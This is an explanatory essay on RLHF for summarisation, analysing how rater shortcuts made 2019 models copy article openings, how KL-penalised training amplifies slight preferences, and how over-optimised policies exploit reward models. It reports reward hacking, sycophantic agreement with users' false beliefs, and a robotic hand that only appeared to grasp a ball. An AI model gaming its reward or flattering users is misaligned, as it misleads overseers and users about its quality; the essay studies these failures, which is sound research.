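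Ziegler and colleagues blame the online setting for their failure to notice and penalise the preference for copying. That is plausible if the problem was careless individuals, because the researchers would have caught them sooner with a slower process. But if most of the raters shared the shortcut, extra time would not have helped unless someone had used it to compare the raters' choices on copied text with the researchers' own.

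### When the copied news summary is better

The case against the 2019 raters is sound only if the reference summaries were better. For news, the 2020 recheck described above gives good reason to doubt that they were. Stiennon and colleagues agreed with their raters in the 20 cases where lead-3 had won most clearly.

Those 20 cases, out of 143, account for most of lead-3's advantage. Lead-3 scored 0.69 points higher than the references on the seven-point scale, and leaving the 20 out would have narrowed the gap by about half a point. The references won by a similar margin in only 7 cases. Raters preferred lead-3 overall even though they had instructions to put less weight on sentence flow, to avoid penalising references that began as bullet points.

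One of their published examples is a Daily Mail story about a Dutch technology firm that hired pole-dancing robots for an event in London. The reference summary says the robots are made of old car parts, have CCTV cameras for heads, and were first built for a show called "Peepshow". It doesn't mention the firm, the event or the dancing, presumably because the headline already did. A rater gave it 3 out of 7 overall. The article's first three sentences, which cover all of this, received a 7.

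The same paper has a more direct test of whether raters liked copying for its own sake. Stiennon and colleagues took pairs of news summaries from a single model and measured how much of each summary's wording came from the article, in order. Raters chose the summary that copied more 49.6% of the time, no better than chance. These raters preferred lead-3 to the references even though they had no general preference for copied text, so the same could be true of the 2019 raters.

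For the recheck, the researchers read the raters' explanations and confirmed that they made sense. That test is easier to pass than having other people judge the same pairs without seeing the explanations. Another weakness is that the recheck concentrated on cases where lead-3 had won easily.

Independent evidence points the same way, however. Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020), in *SummEval*, had three people who had written research on summarisation score summaries of 100 CNN and Daily Mail articles from 1 to 5. Lead-3 beat the references on all four of their measures:

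| Measure | Lead-3 | References |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 4.16 | 3.26 |
| Consistency with the article | 4.98 | 4.47 |
| Fluency | 4.94 | 4.79 |
| Relevance | 4.14 | 3.77 |

Many reference summaries contained links or teasers for other stories, and the dataset had joined separate bullet points into incoherent paragraphs. The copied summaries and the references differed most in coherence, a factor missing from both the accuracy and shortcut explanations. A reader looking for a coherent summary would often have chosen the copied one.

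These expert judges were also more careful than most paid raters. They reviewed their largest disagreements in a second round, and their scores had almost no correlation with those of crowd workers who judged the same summaries. The experts marked the references down. They gave one about the footballer Radamel Falcao, which ended with an invitation to click for more Manchester United news, 2.3 for relevance, while the crowd workers gave it 4.4.

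Two earlier studies had found the opposite. In *Neural Extractive Summarization with Side Information* (2017), five people ranked four summaries of each news article. They put the sites' own highlights first most often, 41% of the time, and the opening sentences mostly third or fourth. In *Ranking Sentences for Extractive Summarization with Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the human-written summaries came first 39% of the time and the opening sentences 11%. Readers' preference between a news story's opening and its highlights therefore varies, and may depend on the question they are asked and the other summaries they see.

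Later comparisons with stronger models support that view. Annotators in *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3* (2022) clearly preferred GPT-3's summaries of CNN articles to those of a specially trained model that copied heavily. But *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (2023) describes one annotator who reworded freely when writing summaries, yet 57% of the time chose those of a model that copied much more. One person's 57% is slight evidence that the way people write summaries may not predict which ones they choose.

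For news, the 2019 raters may well have used the shortcut, but it would often have led them to the same choice as careful reading. The researchers' own standard is also uncertain, since six people co-wrote both OpenAI papers and the second is much more critical of the news references than the first.

### Why Reddit is different

Reddit posts seldom put the main facts first, so copying the opening is a much worse strategy. Stiennon and colleagues publish three randomly chosen posts with raters' scores for several summaries of each, including one that copies the post's first two sentences. In one post, a woman asks what to do about a boyfriend who neglects his doctorate and their relationship to play a video game. The copied summary contains only a greeting and a statement that the couple's first year together has gone well. It scored 7 out of 7 for accuracy, 1 for coverage and 2 overall. The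 copied openings of the other two posts also scored 7 for accuracy but only 3 and 1 overall.

These raters could tell when an entirely accurate summary was still poor. Scoring accuracy and coverage separately probably helped by making them ask what was missing. The 2019 raters answered a single question and chose the first three sentences over the poster's own summary for 97% of posts. The later study used better references and a shorter copied baseline, so the comparison is not exact, but its raters seem very unlikely to have chosen the copied opening nearly every time.

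Some preference for copying was reasonable in summaries of Reddit posts, because a model that often invents details is more trustworthy when it stays close to the post. The researchers appear to have relied on this at least as much as the raters did. When Stiennon and colleagues compared pairs of summaries from a model trained only to imitate references, the raters chose the one that copied more 58% of the time, and the researchers chose it 62% of the time. The 2019 raters went wrong by favouring copied text even over summaries by people who knew what had happened.

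The instructions may also partly explain why raters chose copied summaries. In another of the three posts, a young man asks whether he and a girl he has taken out a few times are a couple. His own summary says that their feelings were "obviously mutual", which the post does not say. The 2020 rater gave his summary 4 for accuracy but 6 overall, and gave the copied opening 7 for accuracy but 1 overall. Under the 2019 instructions, inaccuracy was the only fault that made a Reddit summary bad, and only the poster's summary had it. A rater who read everything carefully and followed those instructions literally could therefore have chosen the copy.

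That cannot be the whole explanation, because nearly every Reddit reference would have had to contain such an addition to produce the 2019 result. The raters probably erred on Reddit both because a shortcut saved them time and because their instructions gave them little reason to doubt it.

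## How a slight rater preference becomes a dominant habit

A model trained on human comparisons can copy far more often than its raters prefer copies. If raters choose a copied summary over a reworded one 60% of the time, training with the KL penalty that OpenAI used for news could raise the share of summaries the model copies from 8% to about 83%. The reward model turns the raters' 60% preference into a difference between the two summaries' scores, and reinforcement learning then multiplies the odds of copying by a factor that grows exponentially with that difference.

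### From a preference to a reward gap

Take one copied and one reworded summary of the same article, and let $p$ be the probability that a rater chooses the copy. If the reward model scores the copy $D$ points higher, it predicts that the copy will win with probability $q = \sigma(D)$. With unlimited comparisons of this pair, the average loss is

$$-p\log q - (1-p)\log(1-q).$$

The slope of this loss with respect to $D$ is $q - p$, so the loss is lowest when the predicted preference $q$ equals the raters' actual preference $p$. The best-fitting gap is therefore the logarithm of the raters' odds, $D = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, or 0.405 in the 60% example.

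*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves the same result for any number of outputs. The proof assumes unlimited data, a reward model that can give any output any score, and a *well-specified* model, meaning that some set of scores exactly reproduces all the raters' preferences.

The derivation holds whether or not the raters are right. Suppose careful judges would choose the copy only 30% of the time, so the designers want a gap of $-0.847$. The estimate of $D$ has a standard error of about 0.20 with 100 comparisons and about 0.02 with 10,000. The extra labels bring the estimate closer to 0.405, which makes the reward model more likely to wrongly score the copy higher.

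Other rater preferences survive in the same way as the preference for copying. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), annotators tend to favour text to which a base model already assigns high probability, even when choosing between equally correct answers. A perfectly estimated reward can keep this bias, and more preference data does not remove it.

Random error behaves differently. Suppose every rater shares the careful judges' standard, but three in seven answer by tossing a coin. Copies then win about 39% of comparisons instead of 30%, and the gap shrinks from $-0.85$ to $-0.47$. The gap remains negative, so the reward model still favours rewording. In a small dataset, coin tosses can produce the wrong sign by chance, but more labels do make that less likely.

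Now suppose the same three in seven raters always pick the copy, while the other four pick it 30% of the time. Copies win

$$\tfrac{3}{7} + \tfrac{4}{7}(0.3) = 0.6$$

of comparisons, and the gap changes sign. If a share $s$ of raters uses the shortcut, copies win a majority when $s + 0.3(1-s) > 0.5$, which means when $s$ is above two sevenths, or about 29%. Most of the pool can therefore be judging carefully while the reward model learns to favour copies.

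In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) apply the same reasoning to raters' working conditions. They propose that raters under sustained stress may come to prefer certain kinds of answer, such as immediately comforting ones. In one hypothetical example, stress affects a fifth of the labels and makes the favoured answer 15 percentage points more likely to win in those comparisons. Its overall win rate then rises from 50% to 53%, and the reward gap from zero to 0.12. The paper has no measurements of stressed raters.

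Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also distinguish bias from correlation. Raters who share an employer and a schedule may make similar mistakes at the same time. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and the correlation within each group is 0.1, their answers contain about as much information as those of 48 independent raters. This correlation makes any estimate less certain, but the 3-point shift would be the same size if the raters were independent. Hiring raters who never meet would therefore not remove a shortcut that each of them finds alone.

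### From a reward gap to behaviour

The penalised reward that PPO works on has an exact best policy. For a given article, training tries to maximise the average reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the base policy $\rho$. Define a new policy

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\rho(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for $r$ and substituting it into the objective gives

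$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi, \rho) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi^*).$$

The first term on the right does not depend on the policy $\pi$. The second is never positive and is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best possible policy. Dividing its probability of the copy by its probability of the rewording cancels $Z$:

$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{copy})}{\pi^*(\text{rewording})} = \frac{\rho(\text{copy})}{\rho(\text{rewording})} \times e^{D/\beta}.$$

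To apply this to a whole model, suppose each summary is either copied or reworded, every copy has the same score, and every rewording scores $D$ points less. The original GPT-2 copied about 8% of its news sentences, and using that as the starting rate gives odds of 8 to 92, or 0.087. With $D = 0.405$ and the news penalty of $\beta = 0.1$, the multiplier is $e^{4.05}$, or about 58. The new odds are about 5 to 1, a copying rate of 83%.

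Small changes in the rater pool have very large effects under this rule:

| Raters who always pick the copy | Comparisons the copy wins | Reward gap | Copying after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | −0.85 | 0.002% |
| 1 in 7 | 40% | −0.41 | 0.15% |
| 2 in 7 | 50% | 0 | 8% |
| 3 in 7 | 60% | 0.41 | 83% |
| 4 in 7 | 70% | 0.85 | 99.8% |

Even the hypothetical 3-point shift above, from 50% to 53%, would raise copying from 8% to about 22%.

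Most of the amplification comes from the small value of $\beta$. If $\beta$ were 1, the odds of copying would be multiplied only by the raters' own odds, 1.5, and copying would go from 8% to 11.5%. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) describes this case and notes that an output the base policy never produces stays at zero however much raters like it. Setting $\beta = 0.1$ raises the raters' odds to the tenth power. At 0.03, the value Ziegler and colleagues used for Reddit, the exponent is roughly 33, and a 60% preference would multiply the odds of copying by about 740,000.

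*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) proves that standard RLHF amplifies majority preferences by several orders of magnitude when groups of people disagree. The paper traces the effect to the KL penalty, which does two jobs at once:

$$-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\rho) = \beta\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[\log\rho] + \beta\,H(\pi).$$

The first term rewards text to which the base policy assigns high probability. The second rewards variety through $H$, the *entropy* of the policy. When a developer lowers $\beta$ to let the policy move away from the base, the reward for variety also weakens, and a feature that raters prefer 60% of the time can then appear in most of the output.

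### The scale of the example

The 83% figure is only an illustration and can't be used as an estimate for the 2019 models, because Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their rewards to a variance of 1 and their paper does not give the standard deviation of the raw scores. If it was 0.5, rescaling would double the gap in the example and raise copying to 99.7%, and if it was 2, rescaling would halve the gap and lower copying to 40%.

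Rescaling can hide how slight a preference was. If copying were the only feature that affected the reward, the spread of the scores would be proportional to the copying gap. Dividing the gap by the spread would then give about 3.7 points whether raters preferred copies 51% of the time or 99%. Real reward models respond to many features, so the rescaled gap depends on how large the copying gap is compared with the rest of the variation in scores.

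The example also simplifies the raters' task. In 2019 they chose among four summaries, which gives a shortcut more influence. Suppose one of the four is a copy and the careful raters follow the softmax rule described earlier. A careful rater who picks the copy over any single rewording 30% of the time then picks it from the four 12.5% of the time. If three in seven raters always take the copy, it wins half of all such questions, while each rewording wins about 17%. The copy is then three times as popular as any one rewording, and the fitted gap is $\log 3$, or 1.10, instead of 0.405. Copies gain an advantage on these questions once more than one rater in seven uses the shortcut.

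The same raters produce two different gaps because no single set of scores can describe a pool that contains two kinds of rater. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) proves more generally that, with more than one type of annotator, no RLHF algorithm can recover the annotators' average reward for every possible population, even with infinite data. The effect of the four-way format is unknown because many of the 2019 questions contained several copies or none, but the format probably strengthened any shortcut the raters used.

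### The proof for sycophancy

Shapira and colleagues analyse *sycophancy*, which in their paper means agreeing with a user's false belief. Their results apply equally to copying or any other habit that an output either has or lacks. (They use $\beta$ for the inverse of Ziegler and colleagues' $\beta$. The formulas here keep the 2019 notation.)

Their first theorem drops the assumption that all copies have one score and all rewordings another. Let $g$ be 1 for outputs with the habit and 0 for the rest. The ideal policy changes the habit's rate by

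$$\pi^*(g=1) - \rho(g=1) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\mathrm{Cov}_\rho\!\left(g,\; e^{r/\beta}\right),$$

where the covariance measures whether outputs with the habit tend to have larger values of $e^{r/\beta}$ among the base policy's own outputs. If $a$ is the starting rate, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the average values of $e^{r/\beta}$ for outputs with and without the habit, this becomes

$$\frac{a(1-a)(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}.$$

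In the copying example, $a$ is 0.08, $m_1$ is 57.7, and $m_0$ is 1 if rewordings score zero. The overall average, $Z$, is 5.53. The formula gives an increase of 75 percentage points, from 8% to 83%, as before. If the base policy never copied, or always did, its copying rate would not change, because $a(1-a)$ would be zero.

When the penalty is heavy enough to keep the policy close to the base, only the *mean reward gap* matters, which is the average score of outputs with the habit minus the average score of the others. Shapira and colleagues connect this gap to the raters with a *mixed-pair bias statistic*. In their setting, a mixed pair has one answer that agrees with the user and one that corrects the user. The statistic is the log-odds that raters choose the agreeing answer, averaged over mixed pairs drawn from the base policy.

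If the reward model is well specified, this statistic equals the mean reward gap (their Theorem 4). If the model fits the raters only approximately, the gap is at least

$$B - \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta(1-\delta)},$$

where $B$ is the statistic, $\varepsilon$ is the average error in the predicted probabilities on mixed pairs, and all the probabilities lie between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$ (Theorem 5). For example, if $B$ is 0.405, the average error is 2 percentage points and every probability is between 10% and 90%, the gap must be at least 0.18. With larger errors the sign can differ. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four answers in which $B$ is 0.316 but the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model has a gap of $-0.066$.

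A habit can also win most comparisons and still have the lower average reward, because log-odds give great weight to heavy defeats. Suppose nine in ten copied summaries beat a rewording 60% of the time, while the tenth copies only a greeting and wins 1% of the time. Copies win 54% of comparisons overall. Their average log-odds are

$$0.9(0.405) + 0.1(-4.595) = -0.09,$$

so the average copy scores slightly lower than a rewording.

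This negative average would stop copying from spreading only if $\beta$ were above about 10, a hundred times the value used for news. At $\beta = 0.1$, copying in this example would still rise from 8% to about 82%, because the policy could drop the greetings and keep the better copies. Under strong optimisation, the best examples of a habit matter more than the average one. The resulting model would behave much like the "smart copier" of 2019, which copied most of its sentences but rarely copied preambles.

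### Testing the prediction on reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement, using questions to which a user has added a wrong belief. In one example, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and says the answer is probably yes. In other prompts, the user challenges a correct answer by asking "Are you sure?"

For each prompt, the researchers had a language model write 64 answers under instructions to support the user and 64 under instructions to put accuracy first. They scored all 128 with public reward models trained on human comparisons. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the answers that agreed with the user's mistake had the higher average score. The rate was similar for three reward models of between about 0.4 and 7 billion parameters, and slightly higher for the "Are you sure?" challenges.

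Next, the researchers split the prompts by whether answers that agreed with the user had scored higher, and applied *best-of-N* selection. A second language model generated $N$ answers to each prompt, and the reward model picked the highest-scoring one. As $N$ increased, agreement with the user rose on the prompts where agreeing answers had scored higher and fell on the others, as the theory predicts.

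Best-of-N also shows that even a slight preference can dominate a model's output. Selection uses only the order of the scores, so a 0.01-point lead for copies has the same effect as a 10-point lead. If every copy outscores every rewording and a model copies 8% of the time, the best of 10 samples will be a copy 57% of the time, and the best of 50 will be a copy 98% of the time.

The experiment is stronger evidence for the second step than for the first. The same reward model sorted the prompts and picked the answers, so some agreement between the two was almost guaranteed. The experiment also showed that a tilt measured on one language model's answers carried over to another's. It did not measure the raters' own log-odds, so it could not check whether their bias had caused the tilt. The reward models may also have been responding to style, because the two sets of answers came from different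 instructions and Shapira and colleagues did not control for length or tone.

They also compared a public model trained with PPO to the model it started from, and the PPO-trained one agreed with users' mistakes more often. That is consistent with the theory, but it is only one pair of models. (The paper also derives a correction to the reward, which the researchers did not test in training.)

### The supervised start

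The 2019 experiments are a harder test because Ziegler and colleagues ran the same kind of training from two starting points, the original GPT-2 and a supervised model. On news, the supervised model copied about twice as many sentences as the original GPT-2 before this training. If both runs had multiplied the odds of copying by the same amount, the run from the supervised model would have ended with more copying, but it ended with far less.

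The table gives reward gaps estimated from OpenAI's published copying rates before and after training. Each is the gap that would multiply the odds of copying by the observed factor at the $\beta$ used for that dataset. The estimates are only rough because the formula applies to whole summaries, while the published figures count sentences.

| Run | Copied before | Copied after | Odds multiplied by | Implied gap |
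|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, original GPT-2 | 8.3% | 97.5% | 431 | 0.61 |
| News, supervised | 16.4% | 30.4% | 2.2 | 0.08 |
| Reddit, original GPT-2 | 3.7% | 71.0% | 64 | 0.12 |
| Reddit, supervised | 3.1% | 6.0% | 2.0 | 0.02 |

With the same reward gap as the original GPT-2, the supervised news model would have ended at about 99% copying. On Reddit, the supervised model would have reached 67%, but it actually reached 6%. No fixed reward gap can fit the results from both starting models on either dataset.

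The difference between the two datasets is also hard to explain. The Reddit runs had the lighter penalty, which should have amplified the raters' preference more, but copying rose less than in the news runs. A weaker preference for copies on Reddit does not seem to explain this, because the 2019 raters chose lead-3 over the reference summary even more often on Reddit than on news.

The gap may have differed between the two starting models because each run collected labels on its own outputs, so raters in the supervised run were comparing copies with better paraphrases. On news, 19 of the supervised model's 30 checked summaries were accurate, compared with 6 of the original GPT-2's, so a copied sentence had less of an advantage. In the previous section's coin-toss model, where raters care only about accuracy, the log-odds that they prefer an accurate copy to a typical summary fall from about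 2.0 to 0.7. That is a factor of three, while the implied gap on news fell by a factor of more than seven. The difference in accuracy explains almost none of the drop on Reddit, where the two starting models were about equally inaccurate but the implied gap still fell by a factor of six.

Another possibility is that the reward varied more among the supervised model's paraphrases. At $\beta = 0.1$, a few high-scoring outputs can dominate the average of $e^{r/\beta}$. Suppose every copy scores 1 and every paraphrase scores 0. Training then multiplies the odds of copying by about 22,000. If 1% of the paraphrases scored 1.4 instead, the multiplier would fall to 1.8, because the policy would also move towards those paraphrases. A supervised model is more likely than the original GPT-2 to write a few summaries that good.

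Raters clearly preferred the copier's summaries to the combined model's on both datasets, which suggests that the combined model had not found paraphrases they liked as much as copies. By the raters' standard, it could have improved by copying more. The KL penalty was not an obvious obstacle, because counting only the choice between copied and new sentences, going from 16.4% to 97.5% is a smaller departure from the base policy than going from 8.3%.

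That result makes it more plausible that training stopped before the policy reached its optimum, or that the combined run's reward model underrated copies. Ziegler and colleagues could estimate the best possible policy in the artificial sentiment task. PPO was still well short of it after two million outputs, the number used in the main experiments, and longer training closed most of the gap. If the summarisers were also short of their optimum, their final copying rates would depend on each model's path through training as well as on the reward. But this doesn't explain why the supervised model changed so much less, even though it produced more copied news sentences for PPO to reinforce.

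Chance may have contributed, but it is unlikely to be the only cause because the same pattern appeared on two datasets. Training both starting models several times each against one frozen reward model would show whether the reward or the optimisation was responsible. Ziegler and colleagues do not report such an experiment.

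## How this differs from exploiting the reward model

The raters in the 2019 experiments liked the copied summaries, so a reward model that scored copies highly was predicting their preferences correctly. A year later, Stiennon and colleagues deliberately produced the opposite case by training policies against one reward model until the summaries scored very well with the model but very badly with the raters whose choices it had learned from.

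### Optimising past the raters' approval

The reward model had 1.3 billion parameters and was trained on about 47,000 comparisons. Stiennon and colleagues used PPO to train a range of policies against it, varying the coefficient $\beta$ of the KL penalty. The policy trained with $\beta$ at 0.10 ended with a KL divergence of 3.8 nats (units based on the natural logarithm) from the initial supervised model. The divergence was 9.4 nats at 0.07 and 19 nats at 0.05. Another policy, optimised far harder, reached 250 nats. Raters then compared the policies' summaries with the reference summaries.

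Light optimisation against the reward model improved the summaries. With further optimisation, raters liked them less than the model predicted, and eventually higher predicted scores went with worse summaries. According to OpenAI's blog post, the best summaries had a predicted reward near the 99th percentile of reference summaries.

The post illustrates the decline with summaries of a Reddit user's question. The user, a 28-year-old man in San Jose who is a keen surfer and snowboarder, asks whether he is too old to start gymnastics. One summary asks whether it is too late for him "given I live in San Jose CA", which muddles his question but is readable. The over-optimised summary begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby", continues with misspelt remarks about his long-term fitness, and ends by insulting his "policy" and adding "pls".

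The same policy wrote almost the same thing about other posts. In its summary of a complaint about a broken fridge, the landlord "stubbornly postponees" the repair. Stiennon and colleagues note that these summaries still convey the rough gist, but no rater would choose one over an ordinary summary.

The over-optimised policy's habit of asking for help probably comes from the dataset. All eight published samples end with some form of "please" or "please help", and about two thirds of the posts in the dataset concern relationships, where people often ask for advice. Stiennon and colleagues also tested their reward models on posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, whose writers are not asking for advice. When they added "What should I do?" to the reference summaries, a 1.3-billion-parameter reward model scored the altered version higher 66% of the time, while the 6.7-billion-parameter model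 did so only 25% of the time. The smaller model had probably learned to associate requests for help with good summaries, and the over-optimised policy exploited a similar error.

A distance of 250 nats means that the policy's typical summary is around $10^{108}$ times as probable under the policy as under the supervised model. In practice, the supervised model would never write such a summary, and the reward model's training data contained nothing from this policy, so the score was a guess about text that no rater had judged.

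Copying required a much smaller change. If each news summary is either copied or reworded, the rise in copying from 8.3% to 97.5% is a shift of only

$$0.975\log\frac{0.975}{0.083} + 0.025\log\frac{0.025}{0.917} \approx 2.3 \text{ nats}.$$

With the news penalty of $\beta = 0.1$, it reduces the reward by 0.23. Raters also judged copies from the start, so the reward model's training data included their preferences about copies.

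### A model in place of the raters

Measuring over-optimisation precisely takes many human judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels, then optimised policies against a proxy and tracked the gold score.

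Let $d$ be the square root of the policy's KL divergence from its starting point, and let $R$ be the average gold score, set to zero at the start. For best-of-$n$ selection by the proxy, the fitted curve is

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d(\alpha - \gamma d),$$

and for reinforcement learning it is

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \gamma \log d).$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ measures how quickly the gold score improves at first, and $\gamma$ how strongly further optimisation works against it. Each method has its own values, which depend on the proxy's size and training data. (Gao and colleagues write $\beta$ for $\gamma$, but it is unrelated to the $\beta$ of the KL penalty.)

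The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\gamma$ and returns to zero at twice that distance. If $\alpha$ were 1 and $\gamma$ were 0.2, the gold score would peak at 1.25 when $d$ is 2.5. Since the divergence for best-of-$n$ is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, that corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 samples. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\gamma - 1}$. Its formula cannot be right very near the starting point, where the slope is infinite. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

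They attribute the two coefficients to different kinds of error. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, and the gold scores are normally distributed too. Optimisation then selects partly for noise, and the expected gain in gold score is the proxy's gain multiplied by

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}.$$

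If the noise has a quarter of the gold score's variance, each point gained on the proxy score brings a gain of 0.8 points on the gold score. Noise of this kind slows the improvement but never reverses it. Gao and colleagues attribute falls in the gold score mainly to outputs unlike those the proxy learned from, as in the gymnastics summary.

Larger proxies had smaller values of $\gamma$, so they withstood more optimisation. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 the proxies hardly beat chance. A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early and did not improve the gold score at any given distance from the starting policy, though the researchers warn that this may depend on their training settings.

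Their formula also predicts a benefit from collecting labels during training. If training consists of $k$ rounds, each with a new reward model fitted to fresh labels, the final gold score should rise by $\gamma d \log k$. This assumes that the coefficients stay the same in every round and that the distances from each round can be summed, but they tested neither assumption.

These results concern the gap between the proxy and the source of its labels. The experiment cannot reveal labeler-preference failure, because it treats the gold model as right by definition. In the previous section's example, raters chose a copied summary over a reworded one 60% of the time, while careful judges would have chosen it 30% of the time. Suppose a gold model reproduces those raters perfectly, so that it scores copies 0.41 points above rewordings, although the designers' standard would put them 0.85 points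 below. If training raises the copying rate from 8% to 83%, the gold score rises by 0.30 and the intended quality falls by 0.64. A perfect proxy would match the gold score, and the graph would show successful training with no over-optimisation.

Gao and colleagues describe this as the main limitation of their work. They mention an earlier case in which a robotic hand, trained on human feedback, learned only to appear to grasp a ball. A gold model that reproduced the human judgements would have scored the trick as a success. Researchers could study such failures in a synthetic experiment by deliberately biasing the gold model's labels and scoring the policy with an unbiased copy.

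Later work has mostly kept the original design. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement-learning curve to results from methods that train the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. It uses GPT-4's judgments instead of the gold score, so responses that GPT-4 is biased towards would score as better. Correcting for length did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

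Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much optimisation a given number of comparisons can support. In their model, the gain in gold reward is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of gold rewards across possible answers, $K$ is the permitted KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ is the share of all answers relevant to a given prompt. If $p$ is 1%, 10,000 comparisons support about 5.3 nats of optimisation, and a million support about 9.9. Beyond these limits, a larger KL budget cannot raise the bound.

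Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For their smallest proxy, the best gold score rose almost linearly with $\sqrt{\log M}$ ($R^2 = 0.992$), though plain $\log M$ fitted nearly as well (0.990). The relationship also held, slightly less closely, when random noise had changed a third of the labels. These errors were independent, unlike those caused by a shortcut that many raters share. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences to future work.

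### Telling the two failures apart

The two failures respond differently to several practical tests, as the table shows. "Helps" means that the output gets better by the designers' standard.

| Test | Reward-model exploitation | Labeler-preference failure | The 2019 copier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do fresh raters from the same pool approve of the output? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Do more labels from those raters help? | Usually | No | Unclear |
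| Does a larger reward model help? | Usually | No | Not tested |
| Do labels on current outputs help? | Yes | No | Copying spread despite them |
| Does a stronger KL penalty help? | Yes, like stopping early | It limits the habit to nearer the base policy's rate | Not tested |
| Do the designers approve? | No | No | No, although they found the copies accurate |

The designers' disapproval shows that something is wrong but not which failure caused it. The most useful way to find out is to show the outputs to new raters. This test is also inexpensive, since 50 pairs of summaries give a standard error of about 7 percentage points, enough to tell 70% approval from 30%. Raters rejected the over-optimised summaries of 2020. In 2019 they almost always preferred the copier's summaries to the Reddit references, so the reward model is unlikely to have been far from their preferences on those texts.

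Raters also approve of good summaries, so their approval alone doesn't show a failure. To diagnose one, the designers need a better standard than rater approval. The case is therefore stronger for Reddit than for news, where the reference summaries were often poor.

The standard fix for exploitation is to collect labels on the current policy's outputs, so that raters can reject a trick as soon as it appears. Stiennon and colleagues added about 17,500 comparisons before training their final reward models, and roughly 12,000 of these included a summary from a policy trained against the earlier reward model. On summaries from the final 6.7-billion-parameter policy, the matching reward model agreed with a rater 62% of the time, while two raters agreed with each other 60% of the time. There is therefore little sign that this policy was exploiting the reward model.

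The 2019 copying model also received fresh labels through online data collection. As copies became more common, raters had many chances to reject them but kept choosing them, so the new labels probably reinforced the copying. This is the best evidence from the training process that the copying was not mainly exploitation of the reward model.

The evidence on the number of labels is weaker. Comparisons between copiers trained on different numbers of labels gave erratic results. They also relied on the same pool of raters, so they would not have shown an improvement by the researchers' standard even if there had been one.

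A stronger KL penalty limits both failures, so an improvement after strengthening it doesn't show which one occurred. Comparing the raters' verdicts at several penalty strengths would be more informative. As the penalty weakens, a policy that exploits the reward model first gains and then loses the raters' approval, which is what happened in 2020. With labeler-preference failure, the raters' approval should keep rising while the designers' approval falls. Nobody has published that experiment for the copier.

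### When one trait has both problems

A single trait can involve both failures, as length did in the 2020 summaries. Raters tended to prefer longer summaries, and the models' summaries grew to the maximum length. To measure the effect, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a statistical model that predicted raters' choices from which policies had written the summaries and the ratio of their lengths. When they set the lengths equal, the rate at which raters preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries to the references fell from about 70% to about 65%. Length explained about a third of that model's advantage over a supervised model of the same size.

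When both summaries came from the same 1.3-billion-parameter supervised model, raters chose the longer one 54% of the time. Even this slight preference can push a policy to the length limit, just as a modest preference for copies can make copying dominant.

It is less clear that the raters were wrong. The researchers chose the longer of two such summaries 55.5% of the time, with a standard error of about 4 points, so they seem to have shared the raters' preference for length. A longer summary can also cover more of a post. This preference would be a labeler-preference failure only if the designers had wanted brevity more than the raters did.

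The reward model, however, favored longer summaries more than the raters did. Stiennon and colleagues asked people to improve existing summaries, then had others compare each edited version with the original. When the edit made the summary shorter, raters preferred it 76.4% of the time, but the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model preferred it only 62.6% of the time. (An appendix gives 76.2% and 66.0% for what appears to be the same test.) When the edit made the summary longer, the rates were almost equal, at 88.6% for raters and 89.2% for the reward model.

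In the appendix figures, raters accepted shortening edits 12 percentage points less often than lengthening ones, and the reward model accepted them 23 points less often. So about half of the reward model's gap was already in the raters' choices. Some of the raters' gap may reflect sound judgement, because adding a missing fact can be a bigger improvement than removing a redundant phrase. The remaining 11 points of the reward model's gap are its own error, and more comparisons could reduce only that part.

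The 48-token limit probably hid the difference. Without it, the policy might have kept lengthening its summaries after the raters stopped liking the extra words. Gao and colleagues report seeing optimised policies produce very long answers in other experiments, even where people would have preferred a short one.

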